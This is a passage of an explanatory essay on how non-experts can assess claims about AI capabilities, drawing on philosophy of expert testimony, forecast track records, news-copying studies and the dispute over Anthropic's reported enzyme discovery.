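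Besides testing an old model, researchers may use a company's cheaper model while a stronger one is available, switch off its extended reasoning, or give it no tools. Small losses from such choices add up. If nine of them each kept 95 per cent of a system's ability and did not affect one another, the test would capture $0.95^9$ of that ability, or about 63 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would capture 39 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration, since the choices interact in practice. But they also cite work by the testing organisation METR, which found that on some tasks, how testers set up a model made more difference than which version they used.

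In a hypothetical clinical study, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it decides not to try a much stronger system. Each person has acted fairly reasonably, but the doctor doesn't learn what the researchers tested.

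The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, and they say that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". Some of the failures would probably remain in newer models. A journalist can check the methods section for the model's name, the test date and the settings. If the paper does not give them, its result is about some unidentified earlier system, and a headline about "AI" is not justified.

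### How far a surprising result reaches

A surprising success shows that a particular system can do a particular kind of task, and perhaps others very like it. AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, which is strong evidence of their mathematical ability but little evidence about whether they can design a clear chart. A surprising failure also shows only that one system, set up in one way, got something wrong. A person who would never make that mistake may still be worse than the system at the rest of the job.

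Both kinds of surprise can come from the same model, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Mollick describes giving Fable 5.2 several hard tasks before its public launch. From a single request, it turned a small USB keypad into a games console and wrote six games for it, apparently without public instructions. It also rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the model did not detect the dullness until Mollick complained.

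Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are now mostly in taste and judgement rather than simple errors. If so, outsiders will find them harder to see, because poor judgement, unlike a silly mistake, is usually not obvious in a short film. He also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. The plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it, but he stopped before launching the business, so he had good evidence that the model could plan one and almost none that it could run one.

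## Judging the claimant by qualifications, interests and past claims

Outsiders who can't tell from a demonstration whether a capability claim is true can still look at who is making it. Judging a claim by the people who make or support it is called indirect assessment, and philosophers also call it second-order assessment. Robert Boyle's readers did this when they considered the qualifications of the witnesses to his air-pump experiments. So did people who could not read code but believed Carl Brown's review of the Devin film.

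The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. He had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the physics behind relativity, but he thought it was reasonable to believe in it because he had good reasons to think physicists had good reasons for believing it. But he doubted that a layperson could check whether someone really was an expert. You might expose "a few quacks, phonies, or incompetents" by asking questions, but you would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about your doctor. You could ask other doctors, but then you would be depending on them instead.

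Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes Hardwig to mean that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind, and replies that it need not be. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you have an excellent reason to stop believing the descriptions, even if you know nothing about cars. Similarly, a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think that the expert's are good, or better than a rival's. Hardwig had already said something very similar, so the two philosophers disagree mainly about how much a layperson can find out about experts without relying on more experts.

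### What an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to a field of expertise and a layperson cannot check whether it is true. A statement is exoteric if a layperson can check it. "This robot's software will cope with unfamiliar fabrics" is esoteric for most people, while "The company promised to sell the robot by December" is exoteric. He lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts:

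1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by other experts, including formal qualifications;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Agreement helps only if the experts have not simply copied one another.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes four similar criteria. A layperson should ask whether claimants have the expertise to know what they claim, whether they are honest, whether they respond to evidence and criticism from other experts (which she calls "epistemic responsibility"), and whether trustworthy experts agree. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can apply these criteria, though other philosophers disagree.

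Anderson's main example is climate change, on which scientists had published for decades. There is usually no such literature on an AI demonstration the day it launches. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but people who share a road with a self-driving car or have to vote on a budget may not be able to wait.

### Answering objections

Goldman thinks a listener can learn something from a debate without understanding all of it. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, the best explanation may be that she knows the subject better. He also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible but much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

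Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, is more sceptical, because a good coach can train people to reply confidently to any objection, even when they have no real answer. A listener who can't follow the content will not notice. The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) adds in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that conspiracy theorists are often very good at producing counterarguments. Grundmann points out in *Experts* that it takes an expert to know which answers are good, so a lay listener can't solve the problem by counting only those. A polished delivery is especially weak evidence at a product launch, because the company has probably chosen a polished speaker.

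A layperson can more easily notice when someone does not answer an objection at all. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who says there are no fossils of creatures in transition between species. A palaeontologist responds by describing a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the denier just repeats the claim, a layperson can see that something is wrong. If the denier instead objects that two of the animals were reptiles, this looks like an answer, and a layperson may not know that it is false.

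Few companies fail such an easy test. Arena gave a detailed reply to the researchers who criticised its chatbot leaderboard, but readers needed to know some statistics to see that its point about margins of error did not answer the criticism. Outsiders can therefore hold repeated evasion against a company, but should give it little credit just for replying.

### Qualifications and inside knowledge

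Anderson ranks expertise on a scale of eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and scientists from other fields. Above them are scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking the statistics, and then people trained in the field. The top three levels are for active researchers, researchers whose work others in the field build on, and leaders of the field. She thinks the weight of someone's opinion should rise especially steeply at these levels. On this scale, the former secretaries of state on Theranos's board would have ranked as laypeople on blood testing.

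The scale is easy to use if the qualifications are genuine and in the right subject, but a layperson may be unable to tell whether they are. Guerrero notes that institutions can hand out worthless credentials, and that people can present expertise in one field as expertise in a similar-sounding one. A leading researcher on language models, for example, may know little about robot hands. Qualifications also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

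Anderson says that experts need both the skill to evaluate the evidence and access to it, but her scale measures only skill. This is a further problem when judging AI demonstrations. An eminent robotics professor can explain why folding a shirt is difficult, but does not know how many attempts a company made before it got its film, which a junior engineer there may know exactly. The people with the most skill and the most access usually work for the company, as Ashok Elluswamy did when Tesla made its driving film. Outsiders often have to choose between well-informed people who have a reason to persuade them and more independent people who have seen less.

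Employees are the best source on whether a film shows what happened, whether the system had help, and how often it failed. Independent specialists can often judge as well as employees whether success at one task should carry over to another. Former employees are useful because they had access and no longer depend on the company for a salary, although some will have grudges or still own shares. The former laboratory director of Theranos and the people who had worked with the chess automaton knew things no outside expert could have worked out for certain.

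### Who gains if people believe the claim

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs by source of funding. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies might mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. But suppose that both groups studied the same mix of drugs, that half the drugs were poor value, and that nobody criticised a good one. To match the figures, nonprofit-funded studies must have criticised 76 per cent of the poor drugs and company-funded studies 10 per cent. The likelihood ratios for a report that does not criticise a drug would then be

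$$\frac{1}{1-0.76} \approx 4.2 \quad \text{(nonprofit)} \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.10} \approx 1.1 \quad \text{(company)}$$

A reader who was initially 50 per cent confident in the drug would become 81 per cent confident after a favourable report from the nonprofit, but only 53 per cent confident after one from the company. A critical report would be conclusive regardless of who had paid for it.

The real figures for AI companies are unknown, but the same reasoning applies. A company's praise for its own system deserves little weight, far less than an admission of the system's limits. Elon Musk's note that Optimus could not yet fold a shirt autonomously was more credible than the video it corrected, because it went against Tesla's interest.

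Guerrero points out that knowing a claimant's interests is not always much help. Everyone already knows that a salesperson wants to sell, and experts also want fame, influence and agreement. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate their results to outsiders, and then asking another researcher in the field will not reveal the problem.

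#### Warnings of danger

A company's warning that its own AI is dangerous can be an advertisement as well as an admission. A model that could break into a bank's network must be very capable, and investors and customers want capable models. The warning may also help persuade a government to consult the company, or to impose rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Because the warning includes a capability claim, outsiders should ask the same five questions about it as they would about a boast.

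This is a good argument against accepting such warnings on trust, but it does not show that they are false. Warnings can also frighten customers, attract regulators and be quoted in lawsuits after an accident, so a company that thought its model harmless would have reasons to say so. An AI company therefore has interests both in claiming danger and in denying it, unlike tobacco companies, which had an obvious interest in denying it. A warning by itself is probably weak evidence that the danger is real.

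A company's warning becomes stronger evidence if the company does something that would be expensive if the warning were untrue, such as holding back a profitable product for months. Even then, the product may not be ready, or the company may be restricting access to increase demand. But people who dismiss every warning as marketing will also dismiss the true ones, which could do much more harm than giving a company a little free advertising.

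#### Rivals and critics

Competitors have the skill to find faults in a demonstration and a strong motive to look for them. They also have a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to be cautious about Musk's dismissal of most robot demonstrations and the criticism of Chatbot Arena by researchers at the AI developer Cohere.

Independent critics have interests too. Someone who has built an audience by calling AI overrated is embarrassed when a system works, just as an enthusiast is when one fails. An outsider cannot find the truth by taking a position halfway between them, because one may be much more wrong than the other.

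It is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest or that anyone can check. A rival who examines a system and concedes that it works provides better evidence than a company partner who praises it. When a critic points to something visible, as Brown did with the timestamps in the Devin film, the critic's motives matter much less. Time also cautions that having a stake in a question does not make someone wrong, and that experts without one may know less about it.

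### Secrecy and past honesty

Anderson lists conduct that should reduce trust. Some of it is a sign of dishonesty, such as faking data, picking out favourable results or misrepresenting opponents. Some suggests that people are avoiding scrutiny, such as refusing to share data for no good reason, describing methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat the work, or going to the press before making their case to other experts.

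AI companies often announce a system to the press and to experts on the same day, and keep many details to themselves. This conduct is weak evidence of whether their claims are true, because people with and without real abilities can both be secretive, as the Wright brothers, Pasteur and Theranos showed. Anderson accepts that there can be good reasons to withhold data. Protecting a trade secret may be one, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a company is doing that or hiding a failure.

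Past dishonesty is more informative. Guerrero distinguishes a record of success from a record of integrity and thinks a layperson ideally needs both. Woo Suk Hwang's team was skilled at cloning but invented data, so it would have passed on success and failed on integrity.

### Scoring forecasts

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best source of evidence. He argues that laypeople can judge some of an expert's past claims even when they cannot judge the present ones, because a statement can change over time from esoteric (one they cannot check) to exoteric (one they can). In 2000, ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a layperson can conclude that the person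 knows something about eclipses, without learning any astronomy.

A correct answer is better evidence of expertise when it is harder to guess. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is only 1.8 times as likely as someone tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. If the question has a thousand equally plausible answers, the same expert is 900 times as likely to be right as someone guessing at random. This is why Goldman is impressed by engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon. They had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that did not.

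Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are unusually easy to score because many had dates. The news site Electrek is the source for the first two forecasts in the table, and InsideEVs (2025) is the source for the third.

| Year | Forecast or promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" within two years | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Never happened |
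| 2025 | Tesla solves self-driving | End of 2025 | Missed |

A list of broken promises may leave out forecasts that came true, just as a film of successes may leave out failures. Such omissions matter less for Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving, because Tesla was still selling its system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in December 2025, according to the online *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*. Every forecast that customers' cars would drive without supervision before then must therefore have been wrong, including any that the list omits. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (June 2026) reported that Musk's predictions had been off for about a decade and still were.

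Someone who knows nothing about cars can conclude from this that Musk's dates for self-driving deserve very little weight. The misses are not fully independent evidence, since the same optimism may lie behind all of them. But he kept making similar forecasts after earlier ones had failed, which is itself a reason for doubt. Wayt (2025), in *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality*, reports that Musk also missed high-profile targets in 2025 for manufacturing robots and for AI models.

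The record is much weaker evidence about what Tesla's cars can do. CleanTechnica also describes a debate over whether the system is now "effectively" autonomous or still only assists a driver who must supervise it. Counting missed deadlines can't settle that debate. An unreliable forecaster can run a company that makes real progress, so a person makes the error of dismissal if they decide that the cars will never drive themselves because the dates were wrong.

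Some statements about the future cannot be scored. Tesla has said that full autonomy depends on "achieving reliability far in excess of human drivers" and on regulators' approval. This may well be true, but it gives no deadline to check. Electrek also quotes a newer forecast from Musk that includes the word "probably", which gives him an excuse if he is wrong again. By contrast, his January 2026 prediction was against his own interest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, reports that he expected Tesla's planned robotaxi and its humanoid robot to arrive slowly. Given his record and his interests, that was more believable than another early date would have been.

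Forecasts with a stated probability are easier to score fairly. One method, the Brier score, can be written as

$$1-(f-x)^2$$

where $f$ is the probability that the forecaster gave, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of an event that never happened scores 0.19, while someone who was 60 per cent sure scores 0.64.

Outsiders should also score sceptics on their past forecasts. *The New York Times* would have scored badly for its 1903 forecast about flying machines. Laypeople can check a critic's forecast that AI will fail at a specific task next year, but not the claim that a system "doesn't really understand".

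### When a good record is luck

Accurate records can still mislead. Huang, in *Track Records*, shows this with a computer model of scientists who are trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also consult the colleagues whose past predictions have the best Brier scores. Everyone can see these scores, and the scores contain no mistakes. A scientist's confidence in a hypothesis $H$ is then

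$$P(H) = c\,P_e(H) + (1-c)\,P_s(H)$$

where $P_e$ is the scientist's confidence based on the coin tosses, $P_s$ is the average confidence of the colleagues consulted, and $c$ is the weight that the scientist gives to the tosses.

Huang ran the model 600 times. When the scientists ranked one another but learned only from their own tosses ($c = 1$), the highest-ranked scientists soon tended to be the most accurate. When they also learned from highly ranked colleagues, their beliefs became less accurate on average, and rank became a much poorer guide to who was right.

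This happens because some scientists are lucky at the start. Others copy them, so their errors spread, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. After that, it is hard to tell good scientists from bad ones by their predictions. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a scientist who correctly says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.79, and one who says 72 per cent has 0.7896. It would take an enormous number of tosses to notice the difference.

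Huang tested two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists consulted no one until after 50 tosses. It improved less when half of them chose their advisers at random, which weakened the influence of the early stars. Waiting is often impractical, because experiments are expensive and scientists are under pressure to take famous colleagues seriously. Huang also discusses a more hopeful model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to consult. The most reliable scientists end up studying the world directly while the others listen to them.

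The model is about scientists who influence one another, so it does not undermine a layperson's scoring of Musk's forecasts. A member of the public who checks whether a car crossed the country by a certain date does not change anyone's prediction, which is closer to the version of the model in which track records worked well. The danger is greater when outsiders go by reputation. If 100 people each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right. One of the three may become famous, and others may repeat that person's opinions. A journalist can guard against this by asking how many forecasts the person made in total and how many other people were making them.

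### Giving experts something to lose

Guerrero doubts that these cues are usually enough. He considers cases where an expert knows much more than the listener, their interests differ, and both know about the gap in knowledge. A product launch is a clear example. Qualifications may show that the speaker understands the subject, but reveal little about whether the speaker is sincere. Track records would help listeners judge both, but are often missing or hard to find. He concludes that people often cannot gain knowledge from such experts just by listening to them, and that society needs better institutions, such as a public database of experts' qualifications, successes and past honesty.

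Knowledge is a high standard, and outsiders can often manage with less. Someone deciding whether to keep following news about household robots needs only a rough idea of whether a company is worth believing, which even an imperfect record of past claims can provide. The decision to replace a public service with AI requires much more, and a minister making it should not rely on a judgement of the company's character.

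Guerrero also suggests arrangements that give experts a reason to be right. At the end of 1999, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. He recalls a story that the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers were flying at midnight. An AI company could similarly promise customers a refund if a car is not driving itself by a certain date.

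Such arrangements work only if outsiders can see whether the expert has succeeded, and a badly chosen target can encourage cheating. Guerrero mentions executives who misreport results because their pay depends on the share price. But a good arrangement makes the expert's sincerity matter less. Airline officials who doubted their own work would have had a strong reason not to fly, so passengers did not have to decide whether the officials were honest.

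## When agreement among experts and news reports counts as evidence

An outsider who is unsure about one expert will often look for others who agree. The others add evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. This is true even when the agreement seems convincing, as when five professors praise a robot instead of one, or twenty newspapers report a discovery instead of a single blog.

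Goldman gives two examples in which more people agreeing adds no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. A rumour is no more credible after a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same place.

### What a second voice adds

Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $A$ and $B$ mean that Alice and Bob, two experts, each affirm it. Then

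$$\frac{P(A, B \mid H)}{P(A, B \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \neg H)}$$

Alice's fraction measures how much a listener learns from her alone. Bob's fraction is how often he agrees with her when the claim is true, divided by how often he agrees with her when it is false. If he agrees equally often in both cases, his fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if he repeats only a random 40 per cent of what Alice says, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is still 1.

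Suppose Alice affirms 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and Bob is just as accurate when he checks a claim himself.

| What Bob does | Likelihood ratio when both affirm | Belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Alice | 2.7 | 73% |
| Copies her half the time and otherwise checks for himself | 3.7 | 79% |
| Always checks for himself | 7.1 | 88% |

The bottom row shows conditional independence, which means roughly that Bob would not simply repeat Alice's error. Goldman describes two ways Bob's opinion can add some weight to Alice's. He can reach his view without her, such as by running his own experiment. Or he can listen to her reasons, look for objections she missed, and agree only if the objections fail. Carl Brown's review of the Devin film worked the second way, since he used Cognition's own footage but read the code himself.

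A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose five experts affirm a claim, but four of them are copying the fifth. Two others have checked the claim separately and reject it. If all the experts are as good as Alice, the five affirmations together count 2.7 to 1 in favour. Each rejection counts 3.5 to 1 against (70 per cent divided by 20), so the listener should end up at about 4.6 to 1 against.

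The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners may assume experts are independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person, even if they have never influenced each other. His objection applies to AI launches, where most people commenting on the first day have seen the same video and read the same announcement.

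### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add weight even when they are not independent. He argues that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples of the guru and the rumours are unconvincing.

It is easy to construct a case that supports him. Suppose the listener doesn't know how good Alice is. Half of the experts like her are good, affirming 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. The other half are poor, affirming 65 and 55 per cent. The averages are 80 and 30 per cent, as before. Bob never checks a claim, but he knows the people in the field, so he repeats 90 per cent of what good experts affirm and only 30 per cent of what poor ones do. When Alice and Bob both affirm a claim, the ratio is

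$$\frac{0.5(0.95)(0.9) + 0.5(0.65)(0.3)}{0.5(0.05)(0.9) + 0.5(0.55)(0.3)} = \frac{0.525}{0.105} = 5$$

Bob only copies Alice, but this still raises the ratio from 2.7 to 5, because his choice to copy her is evidence that she is good.

This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because when Alice affirms a claim, Bob repeats it 66 per cent of the time if it is true and 35 per cent if it is false, so his fraction is well above 1. But the example shows that copying alone is not a sufficient reason to ignore someone. The listener also has to ask how the copier chooses what to repeat. An editor's decision to print a story adds evidence if the editor rejects stories from unreliable laboratories, but not if the editor prints whatever will attract readers.

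Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which sensible people copy one another. Suppose people judge a claim in turn, and each can see the earlier verdicts and has private evidence that is right two times in three. If the first two both say the claim is true, a third whose own evidence points the other way should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. A hundred unanimous verdicts are then only as strong as two pieces of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 4, and in one case in nine the first two are both wrong and everyone follows them. A journalist who calls several experts can reduce this problem by asking each for an opinion before mentioning what the others said.

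### Many articles, one source

In a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues measured how closely news follows press releases. They compared 462 health research releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original research papers and with 668 news stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of stories with it when the release had it | Share of stories with it when the release did not |
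|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every release had led to the same number of stories, about 69 per cent of the stories that exaggerated a claim about causes would have followed a release that had already done so. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since a scientist who overstates a result to the press office may also overstate it to a reporter. But it gives readers little reason to think that a journalist has corrected the release. Exaggerated releases did not get noticeably more coverage, so universities could probably have toned them down without losing publicity.

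Sumner and colleagues could spot exaggeration because they had a research paper to compare with each press release. Reporters covering an AI launch may have only the company's account. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, published the same day, presented the finding as a fact. The headline of Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, attributed the claim to the company, but the summary underneath called the discovery a major advance because the AI had made it "mostly on its own". By then *The New York Times* had published other scientists' doubts. Both articles also said that nobody knew what the system did, which Anthropic had admitted. Reporters can pass on a company's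 caveats as readily as its claims if the company states them.

News reports can also exaggerate critics' claims. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already made the same finding, but told CNN he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking it. The headline of Sabah's Turkish report, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), still referred to a "stolen scientific discovery". These few articles don't show how often coverage of AI is distorted in either direction.

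A reader could easily have seen Mestre's complaint in seven places. Hunt (2026) reported it for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and television stations in San Diego and Cincinnati republished the article on their websites. *The New York Times* ran its own story, which *The Irish Times* published as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). *MIT Technology Review* relied on the *Times* for Mestre's account, and *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) is another website's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article. All seven rely on interviews with Mestre by CNN and the *Times*. Readers can be confident that he made the complaint, but they still have only one source on whether he is right.

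It is better to count the people reporters interviewed than the outlets that ran the story. An article that quotes someone new, such as a biologist with no connection to either side, may add evidence even if the rest repeats the press release.

### Waiting for a consensus

Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree protects laypeople from first impressions, including those of experts. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarises a column about mathematicians who were at first impressed by the results OpenAI announced from its model Astra, but later decided they were less new than they had seemed.

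But researchers take time to agree about a model, and by then its developer may have replaced it. Anyone who took the mathematicians' second thoughts in September 2026 as a verdict on AI and mathematics was out of date by the end of October, when AI systems had proved famous conjectures and computer programs had checked the proofs. Academic papers lag behind too, as Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found.

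It helps to wait for experts to agree on a narrower question. They may never catch up with what AI can do, because that keeps changing, but what a particular system did in September won't change while they investigate. Experts may also agree that a result is real before they agree on whether it is important, and an outsider can accept that it is real without waiting for them to settle its importance.

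Some decisions have to be made before experts agree. According to the same column, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. Suppose an official gave this a 30 per cent chance of being true, and spending £1 million on faster repairs would prevent £10 million of damage if it was. The spending would be worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent, so an official who did nothing until the experts agreed would be acting as if the probability were lower than that. People can follow Anderson's advice about what to believe and still take precautions in case a claim they don't yet accept is true.

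### Which specialists to ask

An AI demonstration usually involves at least two fields, AI and the task itself. Biologists can judge whether a biological finding is new, difficult or useful. AI specialists are better placed to judge whether the answer might have been in the model's training data, or whether a success is likely to carry over to other tasks. Experts in the task may also make the mistake Dreyfuss and Raux found among the public, of assuming that what is hard for people is hard for a machine.

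The column that InternetUA summarises reports that security experts blamed recent hacking incidents involving AI models more on OpenAI's carelessness than on models acting independently. These experts can judge whether a company took basic precautions, but they may know much less about how far a model chose its own actions, because that is partly a question about AI.

AI specialists can stray outside their field too. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, the journalist Josh Marshall complains that many people warning about AI know little about the sciences that study intelligence. He doesn't dismiss their warnings, but he tries to set aside what a program "wanted" and focus on what it did. This habit is useful for other outsiders because it is easier to work out who could check a claim about what a program did than one about what it wanted.

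The best judges understand both fields, but they may work for the company. Anthropic's technical report on the enzyme system has six authors, all affiliated with the company. An outside scientist quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) counted four senior molecular biologists among them. If nobody independent knows both fields, a journalist can consult one specialist from each field and ask them only the questions they can answer.

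The independence test still applies when many specialists agree. Hundreds of mathematicians signed a statement urging policymakers to rely on experts in the relevant field and not just on press releases. The advice is good, but hundreds of people can sign one text without each investigating the matter separately. Unlike the guru's followers, each signatory could have refused, but the signatories may share an interest in how the public values human mathematicians.

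### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA data. According to Recul, the copies collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

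The system that Anthropic announced has a known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a natural system in bacteria that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNA molecules during an infection. They don't know what the system is for, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

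Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives Mestre's side, drawing on *The New York Times*. He said he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team had studied them for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. He later told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", but said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic implied.

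Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

An outsider can be fairly confident that the pattern is real, largely because of Mestre's complaint. If his dates are right, he saw the pattern before Anthropic announced it, so he was not copying the company. He has a stake in the pattern because he has studied it for years, but he has no stake in making Anthropic look good. If Claude had learned of the pattern from him, its finding would not be additional evidence, but his would still be independent of Anthropic.

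The discovery could be new in the sense that Anthropic was the first to describe the system publicly, even if Mestre noticed it earlier, so his statement and the company's can both be true. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems". This seems to support Mestre, but Shipman could have meant the whole system or just the enzyme, which Anthropic agrees was already known. A layperson can't tell which he meant, though a reporter could have asked him.

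Experts agreed more on how much the finding matters so far. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. Anthropic published that comment in its own announcement, so readers don't know whether the company also asked people who were less impressed. But CNN quoted Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who also called the results preliminary. Two scientists quoted by organisations with different interests both thought more work was needed, which is better evidence than two quotations in one press release. A biologist's widely shared post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. His endorsement, like one of Bob's repetitions, is evidence only if he is good at choosing which biologists to believe.

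Outsiders can learn a lot about what Claude did on its own by comparing Anthropic's statements, which Bot Mutiny collects. The announcement limited the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report is more specific. It states that the search ran "without human intervention" until Claude delivered its reports, but that the scientists then "directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. They had little to gain from admitting this, so it is probably true, and it makes the announcement look overstated. But people who dismissed the whole project as publicity missed that Claude's achievement was still substantial, if the initial prompt did not steer it towards these enzymes.

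MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* discusses another objection, that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools, like microscopes, as they should. A complete record of the search would not settle this disagreement, which is partly about words.

Outsiders could not tell whether anything from Mestre's conversations had reached Claude. The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence that it had, because two thorough searches of the same kind of DNA data might well find the same pattern. Anthropic's denial is also weak evidence that it had not, since the company would want to deny it either way, although a false denial would be risky if a court later ordered it to hand over its records. Mestre's dated drafts could show what he knew and when, and Anthropic's training records could show whether the data included his conversations, but outsiders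 had neither. Mestre stopped using Claude, which was a reasonable precaution for someone with unpublished results to protect, even without proof.

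## Tests whose result an outsider can read

Outsiders could not settle the argument over Anthropic's enzyme, but people can sometimes design a test in advance whose result anyone can read, even when only experts can answer the underlying question. In Goldman's example, a layperson in Santa Fe can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by watching for it. An outsider still has to trust the design of the test, but that is usually much easier to understand than the AI system.

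### Blinding

In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged nothing and let strangers question the horse, even when he wasn't there. That September a commission of 13 people, including a circus owner and a zoo director, looked for tricks and found none, and von Osten was in fact not cheating.

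The psychologist Oskar Pfungst learned more by controlling what the questioners knew. In one series, von Osten whispered a number to the horse, Hans, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the sum. Neither man had heard the other's number. Hans got 3 answers out of 31 right. When they repeated each test knowing the answer, Hans got 29 out of 31 right.

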